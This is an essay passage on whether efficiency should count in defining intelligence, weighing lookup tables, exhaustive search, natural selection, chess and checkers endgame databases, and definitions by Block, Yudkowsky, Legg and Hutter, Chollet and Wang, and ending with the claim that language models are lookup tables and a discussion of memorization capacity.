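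Kostas Kouvaris and colleagues tested the idea in computer simulations published in 2017. Networks of genes evolved in changing surroundings that favoured different body patterns at different times, all made from the same set of parts. Some of the evolved networks could then produce new combinations of these parts that selection had never favoured. They generalized in this way more often when connections between genes slightly reduced fitness. A similar penalty on connections helps artificial neural networks avoid memorizing their training examples.

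Evolution of this kind still doesn't foresee anything. It produces good guesses about the future only if the future resembles the past, as is true of any learner. Block's table can't make such guesses. The evidence from simulations is suggestive, but it doesn't establish how much real animals have evolved this way.

### Which resource, and compared with what?

Robert Chis-Ciure and Michael Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), propose a measure of intelligence that compares a search with chance:

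K = log₁₀(cost of blind search / actual cost)

A score of 3 means a system searches a thousand times as efficiently as a random one. They estimate a score of about 2 for an amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food. They estimate about 21 for a flatworm that is exposed to a poison and regrows its head, with changes in gene activity that let the new head tolerate the poison.

By this measure, Dawkins's program scores about 36 if it needs 4,300 trials. For a phrase twice as long, random guessing would take 10^80 attempts, and the program would score about 76 using the same method, even if it needed three times as many trials. The formula gives a good sense of how much better than chance a search is, but scores on different problems are not comparable, because comparing them would make a few lines of code that copy strings more intelligent than a flatworm.

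Natural selection does far better than chance on any problem where it can build up partial successes. How it compares with a human engineer depends on which resource is counted. Calendar time is a poor measure, since Dawkins's program took half an hour in one programming language and 11 seconds when he rewrote it in another. Lenski's bacteria took about 13 years of growth to pass through 31,500 generations, which would take humans nearly 800,000 years. But the bacteria went through far more organisms. There were over two trillion cells in Lenski's flask, while a human population of 10,000 would go through about 300 million people in the same number of generations.

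Measured by energy, natural selection was surprisingly efficient. The population that evolved the ability to eat citrate received about a quarter of a milligram of glucose a day, or 1.2 grams over 31,500 generations. That glucose contained enough energy to run a human brain, which uses about 20 watts, for about 15 minutes. All twelve populations together used as much energy as a brain does in about three hours. In 1998, microbiologists gave *E. coli* the same ability by inserting extra copies of the gene that brings in citrate. They needed vastly fewer trials than Lenski's bacteria did, but their thinking almost certainly took more than three hours and so used more energy, even without counting the energy it took to evolve their brains. The laboratory's incubators used far more energy than the bacteria, but they were only needed to keep the experiment running, and bacteria in the wild live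 without them.

Under an efficiency-based definition, how intelligent natural selection is therefore depends on which resource we count. It is less intelligent than an engineer if we count trials or generations, but may be more intelligent on some problems if we count energy. Yudkowsky's judgement that evolution is stupid relies mainly on time and the number of experiments. Counting these is reasonable, because a method that needs billions of trials is useless to anyone who can run only a hundred. But someone who counts only energy can reach a different conclusion without being mistaken about how evolution works.

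### Evolution against design in the laboratory

Enzymes allow a more direct comparison, because chemists use both selection and design to make them. In directed evolution, they make random changes to an enzyme's gene, test the resulting enzymes and repeat the process with the best ones. Frances Arnold, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, reported with Keqin Chen in 1993 an enzyme 256 times as active as the original in a solvent that normally disables it. Chemists find the method useful because they don't need to understand why a change works. But they choose what to test for, so the feedback is much clearer than it is for organisms in the wild.

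A computer can reduce the number of trials by learning from the results. In 2025, Arnold's group and colleagues wanted to improve an enzyme at five positions whose effects depended strongly on one another. With 20 possible building blocks at each position, there were 3.2 million combinations. Their program predicted which ones were worth testing, and chemists made and tested those, then fed the results back to it. After three rounds, they had tested about 0.01% of the combinations and raised the yield of the desired product from 12% to 93%. An exhaustive search would have tested thousands of times as many, and improving one position at a time could easily have stopped at a mediocre combination that no single change would improve.

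Chemists have also tried to design enzymes from scratch. A popular test is the Kemp elimination, a simple reaction for which no natural enzyme is known to have evolved. In 2008, researchers led by David Baker used computers to design enzymes for it. These enzymes were slow, but seven rounds of directed evolution made one of them over 200 times as efficient. By 2013, another group had put a designed enzyme through 17 rounds, after which it catalyzed about 700 reactions a second.

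For years, results like these suggested that design could supply a starting enzyme but that selection was needed to improve it. In 2025, Sarel Fleishman's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported a Kemp enzyme designed entirely by computer, without testing large collections of random mutants. It carried out about 30 reactions a second, far fewer than the best evolved enzyme. But its catalytic efficiency, which measures how well an enzyme works when the molecules it acts on are scarce, was over 100,000 M⁻¹s⁻¹, compared with about 230,000 for the evolved one. Design had come within a factor of about two on that measure, with far fewer laboratory trials. However, the group built the enzyme's backbone from fragments of natural proteins, so the design still relied partly on earlier evolution.

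## Should the cost of building a system count against its intelligence?

A system's building cost is the resources spent on making it before anyone uses it, and its running cost is the resources the finished system spends on each task. Chemists who design enzymes, for example, use brains that evolution took billions of years to produce. If we count that work as part of the chemists' cost, no chemist has ever been more efficient than natural selection, but if we leave it out, chemists need far fewer trials.

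| System | Building cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block's table | Working out about 10^750 replies | About 50 steps for an hour's conversation |
| Exhaustive search | Writing a short program | Testing every candidate, every time |
| Natural selection | Almost none | Every organism that lives and dies |
| Human engineer | Evolution, upbringing and education | Hours or days of thought |

If only the computation at running time counts, Block's lookup table is extremely efficient and exhaustive search is very inefficient. Counting the resources used to build each system makes the table very inefficient too, but hardly affects the search. Natural selection built every brain by running, so the same billions of years can be counted against natural selection, the engineer, or both. An AI model that answers in seconds after months of training raises the same problem.

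Memory belongs partly under both headings, because a builder fills it once but the table occupies it for as long as anyone uses it.

### Chess endgames worked out in advance

Chess players use real lookup tables, and the resources needed to build them are known. An endgame table stores the correct result of every position with a given number of pieces, counting kings and pawns. Programs fill these tables by working backwards from checkmate. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position the opponent wins. Programs apply these rules until they find no more wins or losses, and all remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so programs need the smaller tables first.

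Complete tables exist for chess positions with up to seven pieces. The first set took six months on a supercomputer at Moscow State University and filled 140 terabytes, according to Irving (2014). Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed a free set in 2018. It covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit per position, according to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The work took five months on two machines, one of which could run 384 threads, or separate streams of instructions, at once.

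With eight pieces there are about 3.8 × 10^16 positions, some ninety times as many as with seven. *Op1*, a February 2026 announcement from the free chess website Lichess, describes tables that take up about 69 terabytes and cover positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. The covered positions make up 1.3% of the total but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

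The complete set is much further off. In a forum thread with another programmer, De Man, who posts as "syzygy", estimated that it would take about 2,000 terabytes of storage (Koistinen and syzygy, 2026, *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*). He thought a single machine like his would need "many decades".

Consulting a finished table takes very little work. The Lichess server calculates where the answer is, reads one compressed block of data and unpacks enough of it to find the entry. In a 1984 world championship game between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, only one move on Black's 66th turn would draw, and proving this took about thirty years. The table gives the move immediately. In one seven-piece position, White needs more than 500 moves to force a winning capture, and someone who knew only the rules of chess could play them all by looking them up.

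### Checkers

In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions. The team worked backwards to build a database of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the starting position until the lines of play reached the database.

The forward search examined roughly 10^14 positions. The team estimated that a search without a database would have to examine about 10^21, even under optimistic assumptions, and that a table of every position would fill a billion gigabytes, even with excellent compression. Combining search and storage took far less computation than search alone and far less space than a full table.

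The team saved only the top of the proof, about ten million positions, each resting on a search of about ten million more. If someone follows a line of play past the saved part, the program repeats the search, which takes about two minutes. With enough disks, the team could have saved the whole proof and avoided this delay. How much of the work counts as building the system and how much as running it therefore depended partly on how much storage they had.

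Calendar time is a poor measure here, as it was for evolution. IEEE Spectrum reports that the databases for up to eight pieces took seven years to build, from 1989 to 1996. When the team returned to the project in 2001, the same job took a month on newer hardware.

### The cost of one answer

One way to combine the two costs is to divide the building cost among all the answers a system gives:

cost per answer = B/u + r

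B is the building cost, u is the number of times people use the system, and r is the running cost per use. For the seven-piece chess tables, five months on 384 threads comes to about 5 billion seconds of work by one thread, leaving out the second machine. For checkers, the forward search and the database together come to about 1.4 × 10^14 units of work, if we count each position as one unit.

| Number of uses | Building cost per chess answer | Building cost per checkers answer |
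|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 years of one thread | 1.4 × 10^14 positions |
| 1,000 | 58 days | 1.4 × 10^11 positions |
| 1 billion | 5 seconds | 140,000 positions |

If a chess lookup takes a hundredth of a second, building the table still accounts for nearly all of the computation after a billion lookups. In checkers, a question the saved proof doesn't cover requires a new search of about ten million positions, so after about 14 million such questions, answering them has taken more computation than building the system.

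If a chess program without the tables needs 100 seconds on one thread to solve a position, the tables must answer about 50 million questions to save as much computing time as it took to build them. In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Yudkowsky similarly tells programmers that a table makes sense when a program will reuse a calculation often and there are few possible inputs, or when computing time is plentiful beforehand and scarce later.

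If people asked about every seven-piece position exactly once, building the tables by backward analysis would take only about 12 millionths of a second per answer. Most of the positions never come up, so the building time per answer people use is much longer.

### Who filled the table?

*GAZP vs. GLUT* is mainly about consciousness, but its argument also bears on building cost. GLUT stands for "giant lookup table". Yudkowsky considers a human body that, like Block's robot, runs on a lookup table. The body writes philosophy papers about its inner life, and many people would say it has none.

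He asks where the table came from. A table that matches a human being is extremely improbable, so something must explain why this one exists rather than one of the countless useless ones. If someone calculated its entries from a description of a human brain, then the conscious process was that calculation, and the table resembles a mobile phone, which passes on a voice from somewhere else. If someone made huge numbers of random tables and picked one that worked, the conscious process was whatever picked it.

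Block credits his table's clever remarks to the intelligence of its programmers. The moves in the chess tables are harder to trace to anyone's intelligence. Nobody had thought of the 500-move win before a computer found it, so it wasn't copied from a chess player. The table stores the results of a mechanical procedure that tried everything, and the intelligent people who devised that procedure did not know the moves.

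In Block's cosmic accident, an identical table comes into existence by chance, without a builder. If one sentence in a million is sensible at each point, random sentences would correctly fill even the toy table described earlier, with its 1,110 replies, only once in 10^6,660 attempts.

Yudkowsky answers that a philosopher who stipulates that the table arose by chance has selected the right table by describing it, so the explanation leads back to the philosopher. If the table really did arise by chance, he thinks it would not be conscious, because there must be "more to it than inputs and outputs". One of his readers replied that he had no problem with a conscious table.

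Yudkowsky's verdict on the accidental table, like Block's, can't rest on the effort of building it. The table gives the same replies, in the same way, as one that programmers spent centuries writing. Someone who wants to count building effort could reply that luck isn't efficiency, and that the count should include all the attempts chance would normally need. That is a sensible way to judge the method of filling tables at random, just as we judge a gambler's system by all its bets and not by one win, but it doesn't judge the table itself.

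### One program, many games

Whether we count the work of building a system affects how we measure its achievements as well as the resources it uses. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky observes that Deep Blue was "a one-time optimization cost" to its programmers, while the machine has to optimize each game separately. Choosing the best of 35 legal moves takes about 5 bits of optimization power, so choosing the best move forty times in a game takes about 205 bits, and a thousand such games take about 205,000. People who know how the program works may find the thousand games no more impressive than writing the program.

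One reader suggested that playing checkers requires no optimization power, and is as automatic as water running downhill, because a program could now play it perfectly. Another objected that solving the game had still required optimization. Under Yudkowsky's formula, perfect moves have the same optimization power whether they come from a search or a table. The readers' disagreement was about whether to count the work of solving the game.

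### Charging for everything

One argument for counting all the work of building a system is that somebody has to do it. Someone who wants to solve a chess position and has no lookup table must run the search or find somebody who already has. Leaving out this work makes it impossible to compare different ways of doing a job from scratch.

But it is hard to decide how far back to count. If everything that went into building a system counts, a newborn baby's total includes the whole of evolution, though the baby played no part in it. If that means about 10^40 organisms, a chemist's total is practically the same whether she needs a hundred trials or a million to improve an enzyme. Every other living thing has an equally long line of ancestors, and a machine's total includes the evolution of its designers' brains. When all systems have practically the same enormous total, dividing achievement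 by it ranks them by achievement alone, as the performance-only view does.

Counting the work behind a system against its intelligence also penalizes learning from others. A reader of *Optimization* remarked that he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but on a desert island could probably manage only a litter. If the centuries of engineering behind the internet counted against him, he would seem more intelligent for ignoring it. Yudkowsky answered that this is one reason he speaks of "optimization processes" instead of individual optimizers, since a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. That is a good way to assign credit for the power plant, but it doesn't measure any one engineer's intelligence.

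### Charging for nothing

People usually judge intelligence without asking what it took to produce. Nobody thinks a doctor less intelligent because medical school took years. A definition that counts only the resources a system uses while running also always gives two identical systems the same score, even if one was built in a laboratory and the other arose by chance.

However, this lets a builder do any amount of search in advance and store the results without that search being counted. Suppose two programs solve the same chess problem. One searches for an hour after it is given the problem. The other did the same search the night before, saved the answer and now retrieves it in a hundredth of a second. If only the running time after the question counts, the second program is 360,000 times as efficient, although both did the same work. McDermott's compiler, which turns a model of Aunt Bertha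 into a table, does this kind of advance computation on a vast scale.

Counting memory use against a system accounts for some of the work of building it, since a big table takes up a lot of space. But the amount of storage can be a poor guide to the amount of search behind it. For example, Schaeffer's team took years to find the result of perfect play in checkers, which a program can store in two bits because the only possibilities are a win for the first player, a win for the second or a draw.

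### Compromises

Spreading the building cost over uses avoids both extremes, but it makes intelligence depend on how often a system is used. IBM retired Deep Blue after its six-game match with Kasparov in 1997. If it had played six more games, its building cost per game would have halved, and it would have counted as more efficient without any change to its hardware or program. Nobody could calculate a new system's score without also knowing how often people would use it.

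Counting possible uses instead would solve this problem, but it would change the classification of Block's table from inefficient to efficient. If people had asked the table a billion questions a second since the Big Bang, its builders would still have had to prepare over 10^723 replies for each question asked. But if the work is divided among all the questions anyone could ask, it comes to one reply per question, which is about the least work a reply could require.

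A second compromise is to count only the work that is specific to the task. This would include a chess player's years of studying chess but not the evolution of the human brain, and it would include all five months spent building an endgame table. The AI researcher François Chollet has developed a related approach that controls for a system's built-in knowledge and its experience.

Counting the work of building a system against its intelligence works well for a lookup table that does only one thing, but it is harder when the same knowledge helps with many tasks. If a student spends 500 hours learning algebra and uses it in physics, economics and engineering, we could count all 500 hours against each subject, a third against each, or none against any of them because algebra is general knowledge. Accountants face the same difficulty when they divide a factory's costs among several products,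 and they settle it by convention. An efficiency score that relies on such a convention is still useful for comparing systems under the same rules, but any one system's score depends partly on the convention chosen.

The most promising compromise is to test systems on tasks that their builders could not have foreseen, such as the chess with changed rules that Legg and Hutter imagined. If knights moved three squares and then one, instead of two and then one, the endgame tables with knights would become unreliable, and the search that produced them would no longer help. A program that builds such tables could compute new ones after someone changed a few lines of its code, though this might take months.

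Testing a system on truly new questions requires no record of how it was built, because answers its builder stored in advance would be of little use. Such a test also doesn't penalize a newborn for its brain or a student for reading a textbook, since both can apply what they were given to problems nobody prepared them for. But deciding what counts as new requires some knowledge of what the builders expected, and a system may do well on a supposedly new task only because the task closely resembles an old one.

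The test also fails on Block's lookup table, the case that started the debate. The table contains a reply to everything a judge could type in an hour, including the rules of a game the judge has just invented. In Block's description, the builders foresaw every such input, so no question that fits into the hour would be new to the system.

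## Is inefficiency the right reason to deny these cases intelligence?

The lookup table can seem efficient if we count its steps, but very inefficient if we count its memory or the work of filling it. Someone can refuse to call it intelligent without measuring any of these. So inefficiency may not be the reason the table, exhaustive search and natural selection seem unintelligent, even if all three are inefficient in some way.

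### Choosing a definition to fit the cases

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky says a definition of intelligence has to take resources into account because "we don't want natural selection to look as 'intelligent' as humans". If he included resources in order to rank natural selection low, that ranking isn't evidence that he was right to include them.

Starting from cases is fine, and Yudkowsky lists some of the results he wants. He would give high scores to anything that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy, and not to something that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to. Some of his other requirements don't depend on verdicts about particular cases. He wants a quantity, just as aircraft designers need to calculate lift and not only know whether a machine has left the ground. He also wants a measure that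 isn't parochial, unlike a "Fly-Q" test that would rate aircraft by the abilities of the average pigeon. Neither requirement is a reason to count resources, because Legg and Hutter's measure is a quantity that applies to more than humans, and it ignores how much computation an agent uses.

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that a working definition should be close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. Only the first standard depends on what people would call intelligent, so the other three could provide independent support for an efficiency-based definition. Efficiency does well on fruitfulness, since engineers always have limited resources, but badly on sharpness, since Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering.

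A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued for counting resources without mentioning natural selection. He defined a resource as something that can serve several goals but, once used for one, is no longer available for the others. An engineer who saves a week on one bridge can use it on the next, so wasteful agents achieve less overall. He concluded that efficiency matters only for intermediate goals, and that it makes no sense to ask how efficiently an agent pursues its ultimate goal. This is a good argument for caring about efficiency, but it makes efficiency a means to better performance. His definition also oddly implies that natural selection didn't waste its 10^40 or so organisms, because there was no other goal they could have served.

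Efficiency-based definitions would have better support if they also classified new cases correctly. The most useful cases vary the resources a system uses while keeping its abilities the same. If efficiency is part of intelligence, a system should seem more intelligent when it uses fewer resources.

### Judging systems by what they can do

Legg and Hutter write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't think it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. A rat's brain weighs about two grams and a human's about 1,300, so dividing ability by brain weight would make the rat about 650 times as intelligent as the person.

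Legg and Hutter consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every system already faces them and the definition needn't mention them. If someone discovers a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They reply to Block that they "simply do not care whether the agent is efficient". They would count even a gigantic table of precomputed answers as intelligent, as long as it could solve a huge range of problems in a wide variety of environments.

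One of Yudkowsky's readers made a similar point with two imagined computers. A supercomputer thinks at the level of a third-grade child, and a phone thinks at a second-grade level with a thousandth of the resources. Even if third-grade thinking counts as ten times the achievement, the phone is a hundred times as efficient. The reader expected people to call the supercomputer more intelligent anyway, and people do seem to use the word that way.

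A defender of efficiency could reply that the phone's program might outperform the other one if it ran on the supercomputer. Even if so, this compares the two programs rather than the machines as they stand. Efficiency seems to measure how well designed a system is, whereas people who ask how intelligent it is usually want to know what it can do. Legg and Hutter separate the two when they say that a key goal of AI research is to find algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation, which makes sense only if intelligence doesn't already account for the computation used.

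Their own measure does penalize one kind of waste, because an agent earns rewards as it acts and so loses out while it is still learning. In one of their examples, an agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second has 36, and the second doesn't catch up until round 640. A system therefore loses reward if it tries everything out in the world, but not if it does so by internal computation. AIXI, which considers every possibility before it acts, gets the top score. Natural selection has to grow each organism to test it, so it would probably do badly. If so, Yudkowsky could have ranked natural selection below human engineers without counting computation or energy.

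Legg and Hutter distinguish intelligence from mere success. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". A player who says yes gets the note, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive by "dumb luck". The intelligent choice was still yes, given what the players knew. Averaging over many environments removes this kind of luck, but not the luck of the accidental lookup table, which came into existence by chance and then replies sensibly every time.

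Their reply to Block is reasonable for people who want to build powerful machines, but they argue only that they don't need to know whether the table thinks. They add that their measure would be meaningful even if no one considered it a measure of intelligence, which leaves Block's question open.

### Spare money and easy problems

Another reader objected that if we divide what people achieve by the resources they own, a gift of a million dollars lowers their score, even though having more money than they can use doesn't make them stupider. Someone replied that only the resources a task needs should count, and a person who can solve a problem for five dollars can still do so after receiving a million.

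That answer stops working once the person spends the money. Suppose an engineer can find a one-in-a-million design for $5, or a one-in-two-million design for $1 million. If she is rich and has no better use for the money, it makes sense to buy the better design. She then gets 21 bits of optimization power instead of 20, but her score is about 0.00002 bits per dollar instead of 4. An equal-budget comparison avoids this result, because it ranks her only against other people with a million dollars to spend.

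Writing ten million identical digits is a problem for both methods. The task counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization power, yet in a suitable programming language, a program for it might be only 20 bits long. That program achieves about one bit of optimization per step and 500,000 per bit of program length. A chess player who always chose the best of 35 moves would need about two million moves to match its total. Comparing systems on an equal budget doesn't help, since nothing could write the digits in fewer steps. The program is extremely efficient, but nobody would call it intelligent, so inefficiency can't be the only reason for denying something intelligence.

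In his reply, Yudkowsky assumed that the digits alternate, which also leaves two possible strings. He pointed out that the short program would appear very early in a list of all possible programs ordered by length. Only about two million programs are 20 bits or shorter, so someone who tried them in order would soon find it, whereas someone who guessed whole strings would need about 2^9,999,999 attempts.

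The three cases rank differently if we judge a method by how hard it is to find. Exhaustive search becomes unimpressive because it is so easy to think of. A program that tries every route between cities fits on a page, however many cities there are. This objection doesn't depend on how long the search takes, so it applies equally to noughts and crosses, where the search takes less than a second. Natural selection is also easy to find, since it started by accident. But the lookup table, at around 10^751 bits, would come extremely late in the list of programs. The shortest way to describe it is probably to describe a mind like Aunt Bertha's and have a program work out all her replies, so by this standard the table is about as impressive as she is.

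Yudkowsky added that it is more natural to talk about optimization when a system does well on several problems. That would rule out the digit-writing program because it is narrow, not because it is inefficient.

### Simulated people and free storage

If Block is right that intelligence depends on internal processing, some machines could be efficient and still not think. His candidates are computers that simulate a person's particles, neurons or psychology. None of these computers needs exponentially more resources as a conversation gets longer.

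He sketches an argument about the third. In it, a robot that looks like you contains a computer with a description of your psychological mechanisms. When someone asks the robot a question, the computer turns the sound into a description, works out what you would say and makes the robot say it. He doubts that manipulating descriptions of your thinking is itself thinking. To make this more vivid, he replaces the computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, about your psychology. Someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, and it answers "Heraclitus", but the person inside understands neither the question nor the answer.

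Stories like this are weak evidence, as Block acknowledges. The philosopher William Lycan pointed out that if you were the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you would see only molecules bouncing about, and might find it absurd that they had anything to do with experience. Block also accepts that some systems run by little people manipulating symbols would be intelligent. He excludes the robot because its states don't affect one another as ours do. But the states in a detailed enough simulation of your psychology might well do so, which makes his verdict on the simulators much less secure than the one on the table.

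If he is right about even one of them, though, avoiding exponential growth isn't enough for intelligence. He also doubts that unintelligent machines capable of sensible conversation have any interesting kind of processing in common, because the lookup table performs very simple operations on an enormous memory and the psychological simulator doesn't. If they have none in common, no single fault, whether inefficiency or anything else, would explain why they all lack intelligence.

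His world of infinitely divisible matter provides another test. Creatures the size of electrons might record the whole table for us there if we agreed to destroy their enemies in a particle accelerator. Would the table be intelligent in that world, where storing it would take almost no resources?

Anyone who measures memory in bits can still call the table inefficient, because it is as long as ever. But they then need to explain why bits matter in a world where nobody is short of them. If memory counts only when it has other uses, as the commenter's definition of a resource implies, the table is very efficient, since it needs only 50 steps for an hour's conversation. Yet it gives the same replies in the same way as it would in our world, so it would be strange if abundant storage made it think.

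Block considers the objection that the laws of thought might be different in a world where brute force works so much better. He answers that this begs the question. If the table can't think in any world, abundant storage only makes thought easier to simulate. Legg and Hutter would reach the opposite verdict on the table, but they too would give the same answer in both worlds. Only the efficiency view can make the answer depend on how much storage is available. It makes more sense for storage to affect our judgement of the builders, who would be foolish to choose a lookup table unless storage was plentiful.

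### Counting knowledge and practice

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, keeps the idea of efficiency but counts different resources. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the total is a weighted average over many tasks. Priors are the share of a good solution that the system's starting state already supplies. Experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalization difficulty is the share that neither its starting state nor the simplest behaviour that would have succeeded in training can supply.

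Suppose the shortest good program for a task is 1,000 bits long. One system starts with 100 of these bits, gets 400 from training and must go beyond its training for the other 500. Chollet's measure multiplies its skill by 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1. A second system starts with 600 bits, gets 300 from training and goes beyond it for 100, so its skill is multiplied by 0.1/(0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.11. If the two become equally skilled, the first is nine times as intelligent by this measure. Chollet leaves out computing power, time and energy, though he suggests that others could add them. A smaller brain therefore wouldn't make the rat more intelligent than a person.

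The lookup table seems to score zero because its programmers supplied every reply and left nothing for it to learn. Chollet describes a similar chatbot, whose engineer wrote an answer to each possible query, and says that "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". His formula gives the same score to a table that arose by accident, because the score depends on what the system contains at the start, not on the work of making it. This is an advantage over a measure that counts that work.

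But Aunt Bertha can also converse when she arrives at the teletype. If we start measuring then, she has nothing to learn either, so she also scores zero for the hour. She does better only if we start in her infancy or give her something new to learn. If the judge invents a game and explains the rules, the explanation supplies the same missing information to her and to the table, namely which game it is. The formula measures information and not how a system processes it, so it seems to give both about the same score for learning the game. It can distinguish them by their histories, but not by what happens during the conversation.

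Chollet handles exhaustive search more neatly. He says a program that plays noughts and crosses by trying every possible move doesn't generalize, because it faces no uncertainty. The same goes for exhaustive search in chess, so the verdict doesn't depend on how much computation a program needs.

Brute force can still score well on his formula if it searches for rules that apply to new cases. Choosing the simplest rule isn't always enough. In one of his examples, a program learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". Both fit the very short rule that numbers above zero are "true". If −0.1 then turns out to be "true", this rule fails, while a longer program that stores both numbers and gives each new number the label of the nearer one succeeds. A search through every possible program, with a good way to choose among those that fit, could get a very high score even if it took trillions of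 years.

Natural selection is harder to score. It starts with almost no knowledge, but how much experience it has depends on what we count as its data. If the data are only whether each organism reproduces, it gets at most about one bit from each. If the data include everything that happens to an organism, each life contains much relevant information that selection doesn't use, and the formula counts the same information again each time a learner fails to absorb it. The score also depends on how tasks are weighted. Chollet gives no weight to tasks irrelevant to human life when he measures human-like intelligence, so natural selection might get little credit for an octopus's camouflage.

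He also thinks people deny that evolution, markets and companies are intelligent only because they aren't human-like enough. In his view, all three fit widely accepted definitions of intelligence, since they achieve goals in many environments and adapt to change. If he is right, inefficiency is not the reason people exclude them. Neither he nor Yudkowsky offers evidence about how people make these judgements.

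One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, finds it hard to deny that acquiring skills efficiently shows intelligence, but doubts that this is all people mean by the word. Chollet wants a definition that is useful for research, and doesn't claim that his is the one true definition. He based the ARC puzzles on it.

### Adapting without enough knowledge or time

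Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, so working under those limits is not enough by itself. According to *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022), adapting means using past experience to predict the future and dividing limited resources among unlimited demands, on tasks that nobody specified before building the system. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) adds that adaptation is more about effort than outcome, so an intelligent system can do its best and still fail.

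The lookup table doesn't qualify as intelligent because it already has every answer it needs. It also tracks only its place in the tree and doesn't summarize its experience. The accidental table and the table in the world of free storage don't qualify either, because they also have every answer they need.

Exhaustive search fails to count as intelligent for two different reasons. In noughts and crosses, the program has all the time it needs, so it isn't working with insufficient resources. In chess, it has far too little time but searches as if it had enough. A program that detected the shortage and examined the most promising moves first would be adapting, even if it played badly.

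Under Wang's definition, people could still be intelligent if they had all the knowledge and time they wanted, because he defines intelligence as a capacity, and they could keep the capacity to cope with shortages without having to use it. One way to test for this capacity is to take resources away. A person who has forgotten half of what she knew can still try to work out an answer, but if the lookup table loses half its replies, it has no reply when a conversation reaches one of the gaps.

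Natural selection does surprisingly well. A population is finite and has to cope with conditions that nobody specified in advance, as they arise. Its genes preserve a kind of summary of what worked in the past, which helps its descendants if the future is similar. Whether it allocates resources in the required sense is debatable, but being slow doesn't disqualify it. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) offers a definition that could also include natural selection. It defines intelligence as a resource-bounded capacity to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves prediction and control, and it allows that structure to be evolved or spread across a collective. It excludes a large random table because having many states isn't enough. The conversational table is full of useful replies, so it would have to fail for another reason, such as never acquiring or compressing anything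 itself.

*Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts. This change would hardly count against natural selection, which has succeeded at making eyes, wings and brains. Anyone who wanted to exclude natural selection would have to add a requirement such as foresight or speed, and justify it on other grounds.

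## Do large AI models work like lookup tables, exhaustive search or natural selection?

Large AI models work partly like lookup tables, exhaustive search and natural selection. Critics call language models giant lookup tables. Some of the most impressive AI results come from generating and testing many candidates, which resembles exhaustive search. Training improves a model by small steps that nobody plans individually, much as natural selection improves organisms.

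### The claim that models are Blockheads

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across trillions of tokens of human writing.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) reject the view that large language models are Blockheads, but treat it as the hypothesis that evidence must rule out. They also set out the case for it. A model's training text contains dialogues by hundreds of millions of people and probably the answers to many of the questions people ask it. Neural networks can also memorize millions of examples with random labels, where there is no rule to learn. If models could only retrieve text, they would be "Blockheads come to life", and no more intelligent than a student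 who finds the answer key to a test. They would look inefficient too, because training takes far more data and energy than a 20-watt brain needs.

Others have held a similar view. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, who in 2021 described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) offers a version that makes predictions. It holds that models succeed at tasks "sufficiently similar" to ones in their training data and fail at all others, so a task's rarity should affect models more than people. For example, a typical model should be far better at chess than at "chmess", which is chess with altered rules, while a typical person might be only slightly better.

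### How much a model can memorize

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much models can store. They trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities. Each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits and has no pattern, so a model can predict it only by memorizing it. As the researchers added sequences, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

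Estimates vary with the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives 2 to 4 bits per parameter, based on earlier work, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits when models memorized random labels. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could memorize 3.6 × 10^12 bits. At about 50 bits for each of Block's twenty-word sentences, it could store about 7 × 10^10 replies, enough for one in 14,000 of the judge's possible opening remarks. By the judge's second remark, it would have a reply for only one sequence in 10^19. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 20 million parameters, so the figure for a trillion is an extrapolation, but even a thousandfold error would make little difference here.

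A model can't store most of its training text either. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about one bit for every 500 tokens.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text instead of random sequences, the models memorized it until they had no capacity left, and only then began to get better at predicting new text. This may be because a model that can't store every example separately has to use what the examples have in common.

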